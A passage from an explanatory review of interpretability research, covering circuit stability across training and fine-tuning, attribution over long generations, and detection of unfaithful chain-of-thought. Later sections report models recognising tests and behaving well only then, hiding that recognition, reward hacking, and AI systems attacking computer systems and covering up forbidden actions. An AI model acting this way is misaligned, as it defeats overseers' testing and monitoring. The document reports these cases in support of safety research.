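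The circuits also tended to need fewer neurons as training went on, though not steadily. In Pythia-1b, half the effect required 42 neurons at the subject at step 8,000, 21 at step 18,000 and 41 at step 50,000. Almost all of the 21 neurons were also in the two larger sets, so a core of neurons persisted. In two copies of Pythia-410m, the number rose sharply just when the model's loss spiked.

For the fully trained Pythia-1b, Yao and colleagues built a circuit of only 18 neurons and one attention head. Mean-ablating it removed 78% of the model's preference for the right verb. Replacing its activations with those from the sentence with the other subject shifted the preference 83% as far as changing the subject did. The circuit worked almost as well on sentences from Wikipedia but failed on templates with an added adverb. It leaves out the first MLP layer because ablating that layer was "globally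 destructive". The same risk makes Venkatesh's first-layer results hard to interpret.

### Retraining and fine-tuning

An attention head's number no longer identifies it if developers retrain the model from new random weights. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained up to 50 copies each of 26 small model designs and compared where their heads attended. They matched each head with the most similar head in the same layer of every other copy. In one eight-layer design, the average similarity of these matches was about 1.0 in the first layer but about 0.7 in the fifth. The middle layers generally matched worst, especially in deeper models and on longer prompts. Weight decay, a common training technique that keeps weights small, made the copies considerably more alike. The largest models had 124 million parameters, so the differences may be larger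 or smaller in current models.

Fine-tuning starts from the existing weights, so one might expect it to leave circuits mostly intact. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, tested this by fine-tuning Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B on tasks such as arithmetic and sentiment classification, extracting circuits repeatedly along the way. They measured how far a circuit had moved by adding up the changes in the effects of its connections:

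circuit distance = Σ |effect after − effect before|

If one connection's effect falls from 0.5 to 0.1 and another's rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the distance is 0.8, even though their total effect stays the same. Chen and colleagues found large changes even on tasks the models had already mastered. The attention components changed much more than the MLP components.

Some of the change in attention may be noise. When the researchers extracted circuits from different samples of the data without changing the weights, the circuits also agreed less in attention than in MLP layers. Comparing the distance between circuits extracted before and after an update with the distance between two circuits extracted from the same weights would show how much of the change comes from the update.

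These changes matter for a technique that Chen and colleagues call "locate-then-update". Developers find the circuit for a task, then train only its weights and freeze the rest, hoping to leave other abilities unchanged. If unrestricted training would have moved the task to other components, freezing them could hinder learning. *Beyond Static Interpretability* (2026) proposes using the original weights to predict the circuit the model would have after fine-tuning. In Mistral-7B, the predicted circuits matched those of the fully fine-tuned model better than circuits located by existing methods did.

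Fine-tuning can also change a circuit's size. In Senthil Kumar's experiments, ordinary fine-tuning on a task roughly halved the circuit that EAP-IG found for it. Senthil Kumar also cites a study in which reinforcement learning spread a behaviour's attribution over more connections, though that study didn't extract a circuit first. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) uses EAP-IG to study attention heads that emerge when developers train models to reason.

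### Why a circuit formed

A circuit found in a finished model shows how the model produces an answer, but not why training produced that circuit. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, argue that interpretability research has focused too much on the first question. They give the example of neurons that respond to only one class of output. Researchers had considered these neurons promising for interpretability, but later work found that they harmed performance and explained them as leftovers from early training. Someone who studied only the finished network could easily conclude that training had kept these neurons because they were useful.

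Researchers can investigate why a mechanism forms by changing a model's training. Biderman and colleagues describe a study that shifted when language models developed internal syntactic structure and confirmed that this structure led to a later improvement in grammar. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traces induction heads to the training examples that shaped them. In a model with 14 million parameters, changing the data strengthened or weakened these heads to different degrees, but their function stayed the same.

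In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) expect that a mathematical theory of training will emerge and complement interpretability as physics complements biology. They expect it to describe mainly coarse averages. Such a theory might explain why models of very different sizes develop name movers after similar amounts of training, without predicting which heads will become name movers.

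This history is useful for predicting what further training will do to the circuit, but someone who only wants to know what happens when they ablate a head in an existing model doesn't need it.

### Reusing a circuit after an update

If a developer uses a known circuit to monitor a model, testing the model's answers can't show whether the circuit is still safe to use after an update. In Pythia-1b, agreement accuracy was above 90% both early and late in training, but the leading head at step 2,000 later contributed almost nothing.

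As a first check, the developer can run the old circuit in the new model with the same prompts, metric and ablation as before, which takes little compute. If the circuit's faithfulness has fallen by more than it varies between samples of prompts, the circuit needs revising. If it hasn't, the developer should also ablate the circuit in the full model, because the update may have added another route to the same answer. In that case, the ablation would do less damage than it did in the old model.

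When a circuit fails these checks, the model may still use the same algorithm. Tigges and colleagues' results suggest looking first for other heads that now perform the old heads' functions, for example by testing which heads copy names. After retraining from scratch, it makes sense to start with this search. Transcoders need a separate check, because one trained on the old weights may reproduce the new MLP layers poorly. Error terms would hide this in an attribution graph's output, so the developer has to check the reconstruction error and how much of the graph's influence comes from error nodes.

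## Behaviour over many generated tokens

Each token a language model writes becomes part of its input for the next one. An attribution graph covers one step of this process, but people mostly use language models to write answers of hundreds of tokens, or as agents that repeatedly write, call tools and read the results.

### How sampled tokens feed back

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, write one step of generation as

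xₜ ~ P(xₜ | prompt, all tokens generated before t; θ)

where θ stands for the weights and the symbol ~ means a random draw.

Suppose a model is solving a word problem, and at token 50 it gives "multiply" a probability of 0.55 and "divide" 0.40. The model samples "multiply" and has reached a wrong answer by token 200. A graph for token 200 may trace the answer back to "multiply", but it treats that word as an input, like the words of the user's question, so it can't show why the model wrote it. A second graph, for token 50, could explain why the two words had similar probabilities. Neither graph includes the random draw or shows what the model would have written after "divide".

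A researcher could build a graph for every token and join the graphs. Hanna and Ameisen reported that each graph took a minute or two for a 14-billion-parameter model. At that rate, a 500-token answer would take 8 to 17 hours, and each graph needs more computation as the text grows. The joined graphs would still describe only the one text the model wrote. To find out whether the model usually reaches the same answer, the researcher has to change something and let the model continue writing.

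### A small error can reverse the prediction

A very simple linear model shows why accurate local knowledge may not be enough. It is only an illustration, since no real transformer behaves this simply. Suppose that something disturbs the model by an amount d₀, and that each generated token multiplies the disturbance by a constant r:

dₙ = rⁿ d₀

If r is 0.98, the disturbance shrinks to 0.13 of its original size after 100 steps. If r is 1.02, it grows to 7.2 times its original size. So an error of 0.04 in the estimate of r can make a stable process look unstable. Short tests don't help much, because after ten steps the two disturbances are 0.82 and 1.22 times their original size, a difference that ordinary variation between prompts could hide. The local replacement models behind attribution graphs predict the effect of a disturbance with an error of far more than 4% after a single layer.

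Real generation is also discontinuous. In the linear model, halving the disturbance halves its effect 100 steps later, but with sampling, a disturbance either leaves the chosen token unchanged or replaces it with a different one. Suppose a disturbance lowers one token's probability from 0.60 to 0.58 and raises another's by the same amount. In a rerun with the same random draws, the token changes 2% of the time. If the disturbance has an effect of this size at each of 100 steps, the chance that at least one token changes is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%.

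After the first changed token, the two texts may diverge completely, or they may reach the same answer in different words. The second case counts as instability if the researcher compares wording, but not if they compare answers. An agent that words its notes differently but takes the same actions is stable for most practical purposes.

### Tracing written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text may not match the computation that produced the answer. In *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026) looked for such mismatches in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by building a small attribution graph for each sentence.

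One method traces only selected tokens. To select them, it first discards tokens the model was nearly certain about. It then replaces each remaining candidate with another token, has the model rewrite the rest of the sentence, and measures how much the meaning and the model's next predictions change. Tracing starts from the last selected token and works backward, using only features at the selected positions. Compared with a method that traces every token, this cut the number of traced tokens by 62–69% and peak memory use by about half. The every-token method ran out of memory on two of the four question sets.

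A small neural network turns each sentence's graph into a vector. The detector compares these vectors with a second set derived from the model's layer-15 activations on the same sentences, and flags the reasoning as unfaithful if the two sets differ too much. Its labels matched human labels 69–78% of the time, about 3 to 17 percentage points more often than those of a language model given only the text.

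The labels are a weak point because annotators looked for visible signs of unfaithfulness, such as steps that seem to justify an answer the model had already reached, and had no access to the computation. A detector could therefore score well by learning what annotators tend to notice. The detector also transferred poorly between maths problems and the other subjects. Shen and colleagues trace what happens within each sentence, but they link sentences by their order and the similarity of their vectors, so their graphs don't show whether an earlier sentence caused a later one.

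Walker and Ewetz estimate the links between sentences with a method called CAGE. For each generated sentence, CAGE uses an existing attribution method to score the influence of every sentence before it, in both the prompt and the model's own output. One such method blanks out each earlier sentence in turn and measures how much less likely the later one becomes. CAGE sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest so they sum to 1. It then adds up the influence along all direct and indirect paths, as Ameisen and colleagues do for the features in a single graph.

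For example, suppose a prompt contains two facts and the model writes two sentences. The first sentence gets 80% of its influence from fact 1 and 20% from fact 2. The second gets 10% from fact 1, 30% from fact 2 and 60% from the first sentence. Fact 2 therefore has three times as much direct influence on the second sentence as fact 1. But fact 1 also contributes 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 through the first sentence, while fact 2 contributes 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. The totals are 0.58 for fact 1 and 0.42 for fact 2, so fact 1 has more influence overall.

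Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on maths word problems with irrelevant sentences added. A good explanation should divide the credit roughly evenly among the relevant sentences. With the blanking method in the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3, chaining the influences raised the share of relevant sentences that got about the right credit from 0.26 to 0.44. Across four models and five attribution methods, chaining helped in 17 of 20 comparisons. The best score in any comparison was 0.64, which means that more than a third of the relevant sentences still got too much or too little credit.

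CAGE doesn't read the model's internals, and Walker and Ewetz don't present it as a description of them. It also drops negative scores, which hides sentences that made a later one less likely. The more important limitation for stability is that the shares for each sentence add up to 1, so the prompt's total influence on every generated sentence is exactly 1, however long the text. CAGE can therefore divide the credit for an answer, but it can't show whether a disturbance grows or fades along the way. This is equivalent to assuming that r is 1 in the linear model.

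It also explains only the text that the model wrote. In *Thought Anchors* (2025), Bogdan, Macar and colleagues had the model write alternatives. They cut off a chain of thought just before a chosen sentence and had the model continue from there many times. They compared the final answers with those it reached when they kept the original sentence, focusing on cases where the new sentence meant something different. Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step tended to affect the answer most. In a separate test, they blocked attention to one sentence and measured how the predictions for later sentences changed.

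Resampling includes the feedback that a single graph leaves out, because every continuation runs through to an answer. But it reveals little about the mechanism. It can show that a sentence changes the answer without showing which features or heads use that sentence. It also takes a lot of compute, since a chain of thought of 100 sentences needs 10,000 continuations at 100 per sentence.

### Finding the token where a run went wrong

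After a run fails, a researcher can look for the token where it first went wrong and trace only that one. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* for 926 failures of small Qwen3 models on four benchmarks. One benchmark, GAIA2, consists of agent tasks, and the inputs in these failures averaged about 12,400 tokens.

Four language models independently proposed the earliest token at which each run left a correct path, and people checked the proposals on which at least two models agreed. The researchers then looked for an alternative token that returned the run to a correct path when the model continued from it. They also required the wrong token's logit to exceed the alternative's by more than 1. They then divided this difference among the input tokens and the internal vectors, working backwards layer by layer.

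Only about a fifth of the failures met these conditions, ranging from 17% for the agent tasks to 41% for the maths problems. In most of the usable cases outside maths, the scores for the input tokens were enough to suggest what had gone wrong. Usually the model had given too little weight to something relevant. For instance, when the smallest model used a comma despite an instruction to avoid them, the word "commas" in the instruction did nothing to lower the comma's score, though it did lower it in a model with four billion parameters. On average, masking about two of the highest-scoring input tokens was enough to stop the model from choosing the wrong token.

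In one case, the input scores explained little, but the graph across layers helped. After repeating a request as instructed, the smallest model should have started its answer with a double angle bracket, but it wrote "First", a word from the prompt's instructions. The bracket's influence rose sharply at layer 16 and briefly overtook that of "First", but "First" gained more in later layers.

Many of the maths errors remained unexplained. In one case, a model correctly began 1.0175²⁰ as 1.4 but then wrote 0 as the next digit instead of 1. Tan and colleagues summed the entries of each internal vector to keep the graphs manageable, and they suspect that explaining an error like this would require tracing individual neurons through the calculation.

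Requiring that one token can repair the run makes the cases easier to interpret, but it excludes failures that build up gradually. For example, an agent may misread a file slightly, make a slightly worse plan as a result, and run out of time, when changing any single token would not have saved the run. Tan and colleagues leave such failures to future work. Their results don't show how common these failures are, because they also excluded cases for several other reasons, such as weak preferences between the two tokens.

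### Treating generation as a dynamical system

Physicists and neuroscientists have long studied processes whose output becomes their next input, and some of their measures can also describe text generation. Ugail and Howard (2026), in *Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models*, applied two of these measures to GPT-2-medium (345 million parameters). They recorded 128 entries of its internal vectors while it generated 256 tokens, producing 128 series of numbers, somewhat like a recording of brain activity.

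The first measure is the Hurst exponent, H. It describes how the typical size of the fluctuations, F, grows with the length of the window, s, over which one measures them:

F(s) ∝ sᴴ

An H of 0.5 means the fluctuations are uncorrelated, and a higher value means a rise tends to be followed by further rises. The second measure, metastability, is how much the series move in and out of step with one another. Ugail and Howard combined the two into an index that is highest when metastability is high and H is close to 0.7, a value they took from recordings of awake people.

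They compared five conditions, with 15 runs of each:

| Condition | Average index |
|---|---|
| Prompts that ask for reasoning | 0.41 |
| The same prompts, with noise added to the weights of four late layers | 0.19 |
| The same prompts, with most heads removed from those layers | 0.17 |
| The same prompts, with very random sampling | −0.19 |
| Prompts that ask for endless repetition | −0.58 |

The first condition differed significantly from the very random sampling, even after correction for multiple comparisons, but not from any other condition. The lack of a significant difference from repetition is odd, because repetition had by far the lowest average. The published averages and standard errors imply a *t* statistic of about 8 for that comparison, but the paper gives 2.48, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

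Even the significant difference is hard to interpret. Random sampling changes the text as well as the activations, so the index may just reflect how disorderly the text is. Ugail and Howard acknowledge this problem and did not test whether a higher index goes with better answers. Their longest window for the Hurst exponent was 32 tokens, so "long-range" correlations here span at most a sentence or two.

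In the two conditions with damaged layers, the damage was in layers 20 to 23, but the recordings came from layers 1 to 10. Within a single step, damage to a late layer can't affect an earlier one, so any effect in the recordings must have come through the tokens that the damaged model wrote and then read. The differences from the intact model were not significant, though, so the size of this feedback effect remains unclear.

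Neither measure shows whether a disturbance would grow. The standard tool for that is the Lyapunov exponent, the average logarithm of the growth per step:

λ = (1/n) ln(dₙ ÷ d₀)

For the linear model, λ is about −0.020 when r is 0.98 and +0.020 when r is 1.02. Ugail and Howard leave this measurement to future work. It would need care in a language model, because the usual definition assumes a disturbance so small that it would almost never change a sampled token. A researcher could instead run two copies of the model with the same random draws, disturb one, and record how soon and how often their texts and final answers diverge.

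### When a local finding does carry over

Some findings from very little data do predict how a model behaves over long outputs. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, describes an example from Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Anthropic tested the model before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour in its existing tests unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one.

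Researchers derived a steering vector for this recognition from a single pair of contrasting prompts. When they subtracted it from the model's activations, misaligned behaviour reappeared at a rate of about 8% across a set of tests.

The linear model suggests why steering can have lasting effects even if individual disturbances fade. Researchers usually apply a steering vector at every token, so the process becomes

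dₙ₊₁ = 0.98 dₙ + 1

A single push of size 1 shrinks to 0.13 after 100 steps. If the researcher repeats the push at every step, the total reaches 43 after 100 steps and eventually levels off at 50. The intervention renews the change each time, so the researcher doesn't have to predict how one small change will affect the later text.

Some mechanisms may persist for a similar reason without any steering. The user's request stays in the input throughout the answer, so attention heads can read from it at every token, even after the output has strayed slightly from the request. A circuit that depends on the request is therefore more likely to keep working than one that depends on a word the model happened to generate.

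Google DeepMind gives the refusal direction as another example of a testable claim about a model's internals. If a single direction controls whether a model refuses, ablating it should make the model comply with harmful requests. Anthropic restored Haiku's accuracy on multiple-choice questions by steering a refusal feature, but this only had to affect a single letter, so the result doesn't show what the feature would do over a conversation.

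A successful steering vector also explains much less than a circuit. The one for Sonnet 4.5 doesn't show how the model recognises a test, and subtracting it only partly solved the problem. Google DeepMind notes that researchers must also rule out side effects. If subtracting the vector disrupts the model in other ways, that disruption could cause some of the misaligned behaviour, and the true rate might not be 8%.

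### Coarser methods for longer texts

A method that doesn't trace the connections between features can cover far more text. One such method is the Jacobian lens, introduced by Anthropic in 2026, which shows the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. The Jacobian that links an internal vector to later computation varies with context, so the lens averages Jacobians over many token positions to get one fixed matrix per layer. Applying this matrix to an internal vector produces a list of words.

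Once a researcher has the matrices, reading a vector takes only a matrix multiplication and a lookup of the top words, so it is practical to scan a long transcript for a concept that the model represents but never outputs. The lens shows that the concept is present, but not which earlier features produced it or whether the model used it. Each matrix is also an average, so it may fit an unusual context badly.

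In an October 2026 update, Anthropic also reports that some token positions contribute very noisy Jacobians that corrupt the average. An improved version, the J++ lens, groups similar activations, fits a separate Jacobian to each group, and learns how much weight to give each one. The learned weights mostly discard the groups that give poor results. The result is still one matrix per layer, so using it takes no more computation. In Anthropic's preliminary tests, it revealed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the original.

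*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) replaces the list of words with a written description. The method trains two copies of a language model together. One turns an internal vector into text, and the other tries to rebuild the vector from that text alone. During Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model represented that it was being tested but didn't say so.

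The training rewards only accurate reconstruction, so it doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their audit findings with other methods. AI agents that used the descriptions were better at investigating a deliberately misaligned model than agents without them.

If researchers know in advance which behaviour they are looking for, an even simpler tool may be enough. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect one thing in a model's activations. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting flaws in how its work is graded. Probes can detect this signal with little enough computation to monitor agents in real time. Circuit researchers could also use a probe, like the other coarse methods, to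 find the few tokens worth tracing among the thousands an agent generates.

### Changes of priority at two laboratories

In December 2025, Google DeepMind said it had changed the direction of its interpretability team, partly because long outputs are difficult to explain. The team had aimed to reverse-engineer networks completely, but now chooses problems by their importance for the safety of future AI and measures progress on concrete tasks. It wrote that most existing techniques struggle with large models, agents, complex environments and long chains of thought. In its view, sampling, multi-turn conversations and calls to external tools had made the algorithms that researchers need to explain much more complex.

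The team was also disappointed with the field's progress. It listed superposition, self-repair and the persistent errors of learned features among the obstacles to complete reverse-engineering. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and concluded that they were good at revealing unexpected things but usually worse than simpler methods when researchers already knew what to look for. Another reason was the opportunity to study newer models, which show behaviour that researchers could previously only speculate about, such as recognising tests. The team also wanted results within about ten years, and gave particular weight to the next two to five.

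Lindsey gave different reasons for Anthropic's change of priorities in December 2026. One is that the models' written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what they do. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The trend also makes methods such as CAGE and sentence resampling less useful, because they can only follow steps that appear in the text.

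Another reason is the growing number of real incidents to investigate. AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Explaining why often requires knowing what the model represented when it acted, or which part of a long context influenced it.

These are decisions about where researchers can be most useful, and neither laboratory based its decision on a test of whether circuit tracing gives correct answers. Google DeepMind's criticisms apply to parts of the method, especially its reconstruction errors. But the team also counted finding planning inside models among the field's successes, and described ambitious reverse-engineering as one bet among several, which others need not abandon. Cammarata, writing two months before Anthropic's announcement, was much more optimistic about understanding whole networks, and proposed testing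 explanations of neurons and circuits with experiments on the scale that AI agents make possible.
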